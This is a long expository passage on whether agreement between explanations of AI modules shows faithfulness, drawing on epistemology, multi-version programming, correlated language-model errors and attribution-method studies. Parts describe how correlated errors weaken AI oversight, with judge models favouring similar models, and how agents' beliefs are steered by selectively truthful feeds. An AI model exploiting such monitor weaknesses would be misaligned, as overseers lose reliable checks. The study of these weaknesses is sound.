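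Agreement between modules' explanations is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the explanations are not independent. If a designer trains one module's explanations to match another's, the two may agree even if neither is faithful. Two explanations that both score passages by the words each passage shares with the question rely on the same observation. Modules built on the same language model may also share errors, and one explanation method can introduce the same error into its accounts of two modules.

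The explanations in the table have another advantage over most real ones, since both are about the same event. Suppose instead that, according to one explanation, the retriever relied on a certain sentence when it chose a passage and, according to the other, the generator relied on that sentence when it wrote the answer. Olsson analyses a case of this kind, in which one witness testifies that a suspect has a gun and another that he is a professional criminal. Their reports support each other only as far as one fact makes the other more probable.

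Suppose the retriever and the generator each have a 0.5 probability of relying on a given sentence, and each relies on it 70 per cent of the time when the other does. If each explanation is right 80 per cent of the time, the generator's explanation alone gives a probability of 0.80 that the generator relied on the sentence. A matching explanation from the retriever raises this to 0.87, whereas two equally accurate reports of the same event would give 0.94. If the modules' reliance on the sentence were unrelated, the probability would stay at 0.80.

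The figure of 70 per cent rests on the assumption that the generator tends to use what made the retriever choose the passage, which is part of what we wanted the explanations to tell us. If the generator mostly ignored the retrieved passages and answered from its training, what it used would be unrelated to what made the retriever choose the passage, and faithful explanations would often disagree. A researcher who expected agreement would mistake this disagreement for a failure of the explanations.

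### Can agreement make up for worthless explanations?

Lewis thought that each report must have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour, then a leading defender of coherentism, disagreed in 1985. Coherentism is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. BonJour argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if they had no credibility to begin with.

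If the reports are conditionally independent, the mathematics supports Lewis. A report that leaves the probability of a claim unchanged is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios of independent reports multiply, so any number of such reports still gives a combined ratio of 1. Michael Huemer proved this in 1997 for witnesses who all say the same thing, and Olsson extended it to witnesses who report different things. Adding more modules' explanations therefore can't help if none of them depends on what the system did.

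Roche (2010), in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, explains why this result seems so odd. If there are ten equally probable suspects and twenty witnesses with no credibility independently name Smith, the probability that Smith is guilty is still 0.1. Most people would be far more confident than that, but they are probably picturing witnesses who are as likely to be truth-tellers as liars. Such a witness names the guilty person half of the time, compared with one time in ten by chance. One report from such a witness would raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 0.1 to 0.5, and a second independent report would raise it to 0.9. On this reading, BonJour's witnesses have credibility in Lewis's sense, and Roche argues that the mathematical result doesn't refute coherentism.

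The same confusion could lead people to underrate an explanation method. A method that picks the right passage out of ten half of the time easily satisfies the first condition, even though its accuracy may sound like a coin toss.

Huemer later withdrew the claim that his proof refuted coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, on the blog Fake Nous, he argues that coherentists need not accept conditional independence. They need only say that, once the first witness has made a claim, the second is more likely to repeat it if it is true than if it is false. The explanation that copies half of the time meets this weaker condition. Once the first explanation has listed A, the second lists it with probability 0.9 if the system relied on A and 0.6 if not, so it still adds some evidence. The explanation that always copies lists A with probability 1 in both cases, so it adds none.

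Under the weaker condition, agreement between individually worthless reports can count as evidence, but Huemer himself points out a strange side effect. Suppose each explanation lists A half of the time whether or not the system relied on A, and the two match 80 per cent of the time if it did and 20 per cent of the time if it didn't. If both list A, the probability that the system relied on A rises from 0.5 to 0.8. It also rises to 0.8 if both leave A out, so their agreement that the system did not use A would be evidence that it did.

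Huemer avoids this by redefining a worthless report as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness doesn't confirm it. The independent explanations in the first row of the table meet this definition, because the probability stays at 0.5 when one lists A and the other omits it. Yet each is right 80 per cent of the time. Huemer's solution defends coherentism by letting "worthless" reports carry information, and it gives no reason to trust agreement between explanations that carry none.

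### Does more agreement mean more probable truth?

Even when both conditions hold, closer agreement doesn't always make a set of reports more probable. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings* (2006), Bovens and Hartmann prove this by comparing pairs of statements. In the first pair, the starting probability is 0.20 that both statements are true, 0.70 that exactly one is, and 0.10 that neither is. In the second pair, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.10 and 0.80. The statements in the second pair are usually both true or both false, so they seem to fit together better.

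Independent sources then report all four statements. If each source is ten times as likely to report its statement when true as when false, the second pair is more probable, at 0.85 against 0.74. If each is only twice as likely, the first pair is more probable, at 0.35 against 0.29. So if a measure of coherence ranks either pair higher, that ranking is wrong at some level of reliability.

The first pair's statements were more likely to both be true before any reports came in. Bovens and Hartmann show that fixing this starting probability solves the problem for pairs but not for sets of three statements. Two sets of three that both start at 0.05 end up at 0.65 and 0.61 with the better sources, but at 0.15 and 0.17 with the worse ones, so their order reverses. Olsson proved a related result for two witnesses who say exactly the same thing, when their reliability is uncertain.

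These theorems concern measures of coherence calculated from the probabilities of the statements, whereas top-k overlap and Kendall's tau compare lists. But ranking systems by those scores raises the same problem. If one system's modules agree more than another's, we can't conclude that its explanations are more likely to be faithful unless we know how reliable the explanations are, which is what we were using agreement to find out.

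Some coherentists reject the assumptions behind the proofs. Huemer argues in a post on Fake Nous that coherence can't depend only on what the reports contain. Two witnesses who each make a claim once support it better than one witness who makes it twice, even though the contents are identical. An agreement score computed only from the contents of two explanations can't distinguish these cases either. Huemer also argues that a fair comparison should fix the starting probability of each statement, and that the proof then fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that coherentists who keep adding such restrictions risk making their claim true by definition.

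Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, questions the use of probability itself. He argues that BonJour's view holds under a theory by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which judges statements by how well they explain one another. But Thagard's theory gives statements that describe observations some acceptability of their own, which is close to what Lewis asked for.

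Others accept the theorems and defend the weaker claim that coherence is a useful guide in most cases. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, tested this with computer simulations. They generated random sets of two to seven statements and measured how well coherence picked out the sets in which every statement was true. All four coherence measures they tested did better than chance.

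For every statement, the simulations also included a true piece of evidence that made the statement more probable. Hartmann and Trpin added this because a fairy tale can be coherent without being true. Their result, like Lewis's argument, therefore applies only to statements that already have some support. A module's explanation has such support only if something besides its agreement with another explanation connects it to what the module did.

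## Are the modules independent enough for their agreement to count?

Agreement between two explanations is strong evidence that they are faithful only if a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in the other more likely. Modular systems can fail to meet this condition in several ways.

The modules may read the same input. For example, a retriever and a generator both process the user's question and the passages. If one passage's title repeats the question word for word, both modules' explanations may name that passage because it is an obvious one to name, whether or not the modules relied on it.

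The modules may also share training data or a base model, which is a general model that developers adapt to particular jobs. If a company adapts one language model to rank passages and to write answers, both modules inherit its tendencies, including a tendency to rate certain reasons as convincing.

Joint training can also lead modules to give matching but unfaithful explanations. Suppose a designer trains a retriever and a generator together, with feedback only on the final answer. If the most useful passage in the training examples is usually the longest, both modules may learn to favour long passages. If each module's written explanation then credited a passage's content, the explanations would agree, but both would be unfaithful.

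Finally, a later module may read an earlier module's output or explanation and repeat it. If a generator receives passages in the order the retriever ranked them, it may cite the top passage just because it comes first. An explanation that always copies another adds no evidence, as in the calculation with witnesses.

Engineers can trace what passes between the modules to find shared inputs and copying, and they can look up whether the modules share a base model or training. But modules with none of these links can still make the same mistakes. The best-known demonstration of this was in ordinary software, about forty years ago.

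### Programs written apart that failed together

N-version programming is a way to make software more reliable. Separate programmers write several versions of a program from the same specification, and the system runs all of them and accepts the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and fail independently, they will fail together on only one input in a million. Some supporters also proposed testing software by running two versions on many inputs and assuming the output was right whenever they agreed.

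Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate program that had already gone through several million tests.

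The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, whereas Knight and Leveson's model of independent failure predicts only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line. When they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student allowed for only one of these cases. This made one program fail on 231 inputs and another fail on 37 of the same inputs.

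About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make the same mistakes there. They also suggested that testing may catch the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. The same could happen with explanations, because a developer who fixes the odd-looking ones will leave the mistakes that look reasonable.

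The experiment covered one small problem, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version systems may be less reliable than the theory predicts. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers answered that these critics had made inaccurate statements about their work.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment using coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, instead of the students. The models came from several companies and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they attempted, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

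The most common fault was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs had failures. In 87 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Ron and colleagues also tried majority voting in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed on 419 inputs, against 10,469 for the worst single program. Within each programming language, the number of inputs on which at least two programs failed together was also 419, which suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes and left the shared ones.

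Mixing models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, studied programs that twelve language models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30 per cent of the possible gain.

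### Language models that make the same mistake

When the modules are language models, researchers can measure shared errors by asking many models the same questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Plain agreement would be misleading, because any two accurate models agree on most questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if models chose at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, it was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

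If wrong explanations matched 42 per cent of the time, agreement would be much weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. In the earlier example with ten passages, a match gave a probability of 0.80 that the system had relied on the named passage. If wrong explanations matched that often, the probability would be only 0.51.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. An engineer who buys modules from two suppliers therefore can't assume that they are independent.

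Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure called CAPA, which adjusts agreement for accuracy:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each chose at random according to the probabilities it gives the options. Expected agreement is what that probability would be if the models were independent but just as accurate. Suppose two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options. Independent models would both pick the right option with probability 0.64 and the same wrong one with probability 0.013, so expected agreement is 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is 0.28. A CAPA of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent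 ones would.

"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the higher their scores on CAPA, which measures how much models' mistakes overlap. When nine models judged other models' written answers, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjustment for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a much smaller model from its own family 71 per cent correct and Llama-3.1-70B 67 per cent correct, although the small model had scored 41 per cent and Llama 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A module that checks another module's explanation could show the same bias, and approve a mistake because it would have made that mistake too.

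The overlap persists in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies and were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. A standard formula converts such a correlation into a number of independent judges:

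effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three judges it gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Ten judges made from five small open models, each with two prompts, had a correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5.

Hossain and colleagues could not determine why the models' errors were correlated. Errors were about as correlated among leading models from different companies as among three Google models. Extra training on judging responses slightly lowered the correlation between small models' errors. The errors of leading and small models were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07), so adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the best panel, which had only GPT, Claude and Grok.

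Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how reliable unanimous verdicts are. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, on items that 100 people had also labelled. The effective number of independent judges was 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the judges were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for majority votes over all the items. Unanimity was therefore evidence that a verdict was correct, but much weaker evidence than it would have been from independent judges, whose unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. Hard items, those on which the human labellers disagreed most, explained only about 7 per cent of the panel's overall shortfall from independent voting.

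Voting can still work well for some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), researchers used the consensus of several models to pick the best of twelve candidate solutions to reasoning problems. This did better than every other method tested that had no access to the right answers, and the researchers credit this to errors that the models did not share. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, found no consistent gain in truthfulness from polling across five benchmarks, even at 25 times the cost of a single answer. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

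This difference is probably due in part to the number of possible wrong answers. A hard maths problem has many, so mistakes seldom match, whereas a legal question may have one tempting wrong option that accounts for most mistakes. An explanation that names one passage out of ten is closer to the legal question, because it has few ways to be wrong.

### Shared wrong answers and shared unfaithful explanations

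All these studies measured answers, and a wrong answer can have a faithful explanation. If two modules both rely on the page that gave Bonn as Germany's capital, and both explanations name it, the modules share an error but their explanations are faithful. Two modules can also both be right while their explanations give the same false account of what they did. The correlations above therefore don't show how often unfaithful explanations match.

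Measuring that requires cases in which researchers already know what each module relied on, and none of these studies had such cases. Goel and colleagues limited their study to multiple-choice questions and called for a way to measure similarity in free text and reasoning.

The results are still a reason for concern about written explanations, because the same training shapes both a language model's answers and the reasons it writes for them. Models that converge on the same tempting wrong answer may also converge on the same convincing reason. This risk is lower for an attribution that a program calculates by removing passages and rerunning the generator, because the model doesn't write it.

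The nearest evidence comes from one model used in several languages. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) compared the chains of thought that a model wrote for the same question in different languages. On one question, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same wrong answer in all seven languages, and the chains of thought that the paper compared contained the same misinterpretation. Overall similarity between the texts was about 0.80 whether or not the answers had been verified as correct, so it could not distinguish sound agreement from a shared mistake. This too tests whether the reasoning was right, not whether the texts described how the model reached its answer.

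### Consensus among agents as an explanation

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa et al., 2025) proposes using consensus among models as a basis for explaining what a system of agents does. The system sends the same prompt and input to several models, such as GPT, Gemini and Claude, and none sees the others' outputs. A separate model, the reasoning agent, then compares the outputs, removes unsupported claims, reinforces the points of agreement and writes the final result. The system keeps every intermediate output. Bandara and colleagues argue that readers can understand a decision by seeing where the models agreed and differed, and that this is better than asking one model to justify itself.

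They applied the design to podcast scripts, reflex measurements, dental images, psychiatric diagnosis and radio signals. For the podcasts, Llama-4, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 each wrote a script from the same news articles, and they report that consolidating the scripts substantially reduced invented statements compared with using a single model. Their criteria for explainability are visible alternatives and consistent reasoning, which a system could satisfy without any of its explanations being faithful.

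Keeping the models apart prevents copying, but they still receive the same prompt and input, and their training may overlap. The reasoning agent also discards outliers, which can remove the right answer when most models share a mistake. On the Colombian legal questions, at least one of the 15 models was right 98.4 per cent of the time, so the right answer was often in the minority. Comparing the outputs shows only how much they vary, not why any one model produced its output. The saved intermediate outputs are more useful for this, since engineers can use them to check what the reasoning agent received.

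Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, argue that systems should not always try to reach consensus. When a decision depends on values, such as whether to remove an offensive post, disagreement may reflect a real conflict that a vote would hide. They gave 600 posts to five agents built on one base model and told each agent to take a different perspective, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each agent wrote out its reasoning and voted to keep or remove each post. They sorted the posts by whether the agents' reasoning was similar and whether their votes agreed, then looked up how much human annotators had disagreed about each post, on a scale from 0 to 1.

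| Agents' reasoning | Agents' votes | Posts | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 118 | 0.35 |
| Similar | Agree | 24 | 0.64 |
| Different | Disagree | 382 | 0.75 |
| Similar | Disagree | 76 | 0.78 |

People disagreed least about the posts on which the agents reached the same verdict by different reasoning. They disagreed more when the agents' reasoning was also similar, although there were only 24 such posts. This may be because five similar texts from one base model amount to little more than one opinion repeated. A score that rewards matching explanations would wrongly rank the posts with similar reasoning above those with different reasoning.

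Wawer and Chudziak propose that a system should look for more context when the agents differ in both reasoning and votes, and send the post to a person when they reason alike but vote differently. The evidence for treating these cases differently is thin, since average human disagreement was 0.75 in one case and 0.78 in the other. They call this comparison a "faithfulness check", but it tests whether their categories track human disagreement, not whether the agents' texts describe how they arrived at their votes.

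Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested separate agents that all drew on one source. Five agents each read the same feed of social media posts about a news event. The posts were true but did not establish a particular claim about the event. Each agent wrote a report with its reasoning and confidence, then decided whether the feed supported the claim.

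Of the 14 models tested on 1,090 such claims, 12 accepted more than 65 per cent. When the five agents took a majority vote, acceptance was still 60 to 75 per cent, depending on the group of models. A further model, acting as judge with access to the feed and all five reports, accepted 58 to 70 per cent. The five reports rested on one source and often on the same unsupported inference, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The reports may well have described the agents' reasoning faithfully, but the judge, which could read that reasoning, often missed the gap in it.

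Letting agents read one another's views doesn't reliably solve the problem either. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) studied groups of small open models that exchanged views about factual claims. Some groups confidently agreed on false claims, and how the agents were connected had little influence on a group's final views. The paper recommends testing a model in pairs, on claims already known to be false, before using it in a group.

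A check against the source worked better in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Their monitor looked for any single post that directly supported the claim, and passed its assessment to the agents along with the unchanged feed. The agents' decisions became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model and on whether the posts used real names.

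## How much of the agreement comes from the explanation method?

An attribution depends partly on what the module did and partly on how the explanation method turns that into scores. If an engineer explains two modules with the same method, the explanations may agree because of the method. Using a different method for each module may make the explanations disagree even when the modules relied on the same things.

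Suppose two modules process the same four pixels, with brightness 0, 0, 3 and 1. The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how much a module's output changes when one pixel changes slightly. The gradients are 9, 4, 1 and 2 for one module, and 1, 8, 2 and 3 for the other. The first pixel scores highest for one module and the second pixel for the other, so the explanations disagree. Another common method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. The scores are now 0, 0, 3 and 2 for one module, and 0, 0, 6 and 3 for the other, so both explanations rank the third pixel highest, followed by the fourth. They agree because this method gives a black pixel a score of 0, however strongly the module would respond to a change in it.

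In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 84 per cent of practitioners said they came across conflicting explanations in their everyday work.

### Judging explanation methods by whether they agree

Researchers rarely know what a correct attribution for a neural network would be, and they have no standard way to test one. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and found no consensus on which to use. One shortcut is to check whether a method agrees with established methods.

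This practice goes back to *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and passes a weighted average of the words' vectors to the rest of the network. People often present these weights as an explanation. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful weights would correlate with other measures of importance, and that changing them would change the prediction.

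Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with gradients and with leave-one-out scores, which measure how much the output changes when a word is deleted. In a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, the average Kendall's tau between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and the type of answer. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, the average ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suggested that the weight on one word in the BiLSTM may also reflect many other words, because the network mixes them before it computes the weights.

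They also searched for very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but weights that emphasised "was" gave the same prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative attention weights treats the weights as separate from the network that computes them. The network might never produce the alternatives, as Jain and Wallace had acknowledged. Jain and Wallace had also warned against treating gradients and leave-one-out scores as the ground truth for judging attention. Several later papers nevertheless presented closer agreement with such methods as evidence that a new version of attention was more faithful.

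Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, called this practice "agreement as evaluation" and tested whether the established methods agree with one another. They compared five of these methods, along with attention. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour on altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input. DeepLIFT compares the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on a baseline. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP approximate Shapley values, building on Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT respectively.

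The researchers trained a BiLSTM and DistilBERT, a small transformer (the kind of network behind today's language models), on five datasets. Two contain film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and three contain pairs of sentences to compare. They then explained 500 examples from each dataset. The table gives the average tau between pairs of methods. Its last three rows are for one dataset of sentences from film reviews.

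| Methods compared | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs without attention, leaving out near-duplicates | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Attention and each other method | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.81 | 0.04 |

Across both networks, the average agreement between methods other than attention was 0.27. Neely and colleagues excluded two pairs from the averages, Integrated Gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, because the methods in each pair are nearly the same algorithm. If a researcher had tested Grad-SHAP only against Integrated Gradients on the BiLSTM, it would have looked almost perfect, but the agreement would have reflected the similarity of the two algorithms.

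Neely and colleagues rejected agreement as a test rather than conclude that at most one of these methods explains DistilBERT well. A ranking of words records only a small part of what a network does, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. For example, if two words together show that one sentence contradicts another, there may be no fact about which word matters more.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) used gradients, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT to explain the choices of a neural network that plans delivery routes. The researchers then altered the stop with the highest attribution and counted how often the network's choice changed. The average rates for the three methods were within 0.02 of one another, so by this measure they were about equally faithful, yet they highlighted different groups of inputs.

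Part of the disagreement also comes from the measure. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) show heatmaps of one film review in which nearly all the methods highlight the word "technically". The average rank correlation (tau) between the methods is only 0.01, because tau also counts the order of all the words that hardly matter. They advise researchers to stop using rank correlation to test attention, and to check explanations against human intuition, which tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, possibly alongside diagnostic tests.

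Their objection is weaker when two methods are meant to measure the same thing. Shanklin and colleagues make a similar point about measures of faithfulness. They say that checking whether two measures converge is a proper test if both are meant to capture one agreed quantity. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both estimate Shapley values, so if they use the same baselines, a tau of 0.04 between them means that at least one estimate is poor. LIME and DeepLIFT don't estimate a common quantity, so a low tau between them is much less informative.

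Close agreement can be equally uninformative. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) studied 116 features inside a model by changing their strength and measuring the effect. With a linear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a third method gave the same results. Their scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects but almost none (−0.05) with the direction, while the classifier's own weights had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction. The three methods therefore agreed even though none of them captured the direction.

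These studies all compare several methods on one model, so they show how much disagreement the choice of method can cause, but not how often the explanations of different modules agree. If methods have an average tau of 0.11 on a single transformer, a tau of 0.11 between a retriever explained with LIME and a generator explained with DeepLIFT is almost no evidence of whether the two modules relied on the same words. Using one method for both modules avoids this problem, but the explanations may then agree because the method always produces similar results.

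### Explanations that barely depend on the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this directly. A saliency map is an attribution for a picture, shown as a heatmap. The researchers replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, which destroyed what it had learned. A map that describes the trained network should change a great deal when this happens.

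Maps from plain gradients changed, as did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients to find the regions that matter in a late layer. Maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, stayed almost the same, as did maps from Guided GradCAM, which combines Guided BackProp with GradCAM. Guided BackProp's maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without any training.

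In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the network again. It memorised more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels, but could only guess on new pictures. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in each picture, and a reader could easily have mistaken this for a sensible explanation.

The trained network and the random one are like two modules that have learned nothing in common, yet their Guided BackProp explanations would agree. If an engineer used this method to explain a car's object detector and its planner, both maps might highlight a pedestrian's outline even if the pedestrian had no effect on the planner's output.

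The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After randomisation, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the sizes of the scores still correlated substantially with those from before. But the correlation between the signed scores fell almost to zero as soon as the top layers were random. An agreement measure that ignores signs could therefore show a match between a trained module and a random one.

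*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the conclusion about Guided BackProp, arguing that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. When a picture contains a single object, that object is the natural one to highlight, whichever network produced the map. The paper therefore used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided BackProp highlighted the one that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those for a random network. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned, though pictures with one object may not show this.

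To help find out how much of the agreement between two modules comes from the explanation method, engineers can replace one module's weights with random numbers, explain it again with the same method, and recompute the agreement score. If the score drops only from 0.7 to 0.6, little of the agreement comes from what that module learned. The rest could come from the method, the shared input or the module's architecture. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* compared trained networks with random ones and found that, in one of its designs, part of the attribution came from the network's architecture and not from training.

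Passing such a test doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because a method's output can depend on a module's weights and still be wrong about what the module relied on.

### Comparing modules by the stability of their explanations

The choice of method can also change which model seems to have the most stable explanations. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, a position paper at the machine learning conference ICML, compared three highly accurate networks that classify chest X-rays as normal or as showing one of four conditions. They trained each network in two phases, first adjusting only its final part and then the deeper layers as well. They made heatmaps after each phase and measured their overlap by dividing the area highlighted both times by the area highlighted at least once. They used only the 2,430 images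 that all three networks classified correctly in both phases.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network with LayerCAM and DenseNet201 is second, but their order reverses with Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 is last with both. The difference between the methods is largest for some diseases, such as COVID-19, where InceptionV3's overlap is 0.720 with LayerCAM and 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. Both methods are related to GradCAM, and less similar methods might differ more.

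Elangovan and Ting conclude that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They accept the objection that different methods measure different things and should be expected to disagree, but argue that this makes results from a single method even less suitable for general claims. They want researchers to report at least two methods with different mathematical foundations, and regulators to require makers of medical devices to name the method they use.

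They also recommend choosing DenseNet201 over equally accurate networks because its two scores are so close. This advice is less convincing because each score measures how similar a method's maps are to its own earlier maps, so two equal scores don't show that LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ highlighted the same regions. Stability isn't always desirable either. The second phase of training changed the networks, and if a network began to rely on different parts of the X-ray, a faithful map would change too.

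The same caution applies to modules. If an engineer finds that a retriever's explanations are more stable than a generator's, another explanation method may give the opposite result.

### Training a model until its explanations agree

Designers can also train a model so that different methods agree about it, as Schwarzschild and colleagues did. They added a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

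loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error + λ × disagreement

The designer chooses the weight λ, between 0 and 1. When λ is 0, the network trains as usual. The main comparisons used 0.5. Disagreement is low when two attribution methods give the inputs similar scores and rank them in a similar order. The researchers used plain gradients, which describe the network's behaviour at one input, and Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradients along a path to that input. If the network's output is linear in its inputs, the gradient is the same everywhere and the two methods match.

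Training for agreement made the networks more linear. But when the researchers made other networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, agreement between the methods hardly improved. The training therefore did something besides making the networks more linear, though the experiments don't show what.

Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure whether faithfulness rose along with agreement, because they had no correct attributions to compare with. Their closest test was the one with useless random inputs. The largest improvement was on bank marketing data with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. The share of SmoothGrad explanations with a useless input in the top five fell from 43.1 per cent to less than 1 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test can't show whether the explanations improved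 or the network stopped responding to random inputs. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't by itself make a model more interpretable.

This kind of training changes the network but not the explanation methods. If a designer used it on a retriever and a generator, the modules' explanations might be faithful to the retrained modules but would no longer describe the original ones.

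### Does combining explanations make them more faithful?

Researchers have also tried to make use of disagreement by combining several explanations of one model. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this to help. Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, prove the following for a large class of quality measures:

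error of the combination = average error of the explanations − average squared distance between the explanations and the combination

Suppose the right score for a word is 5, and two methods give it 4 and 7. Their squared errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Averaging the two scores gives a combined score of 5.5. Each method is 1.5 away from it, so the average squared distance is 2.25. The squared error of the combined score is 2.5 − 2.25 = 0.25, which is smaller than either method's.

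The gain comes entirely from the difference between the methods. If both had given 7, combining them would not have helped. A combination is never worse than the average method, but it can be worse than the best one. If the methods had given 5 and 7, the combined score would have been 6, which is worse than 5.

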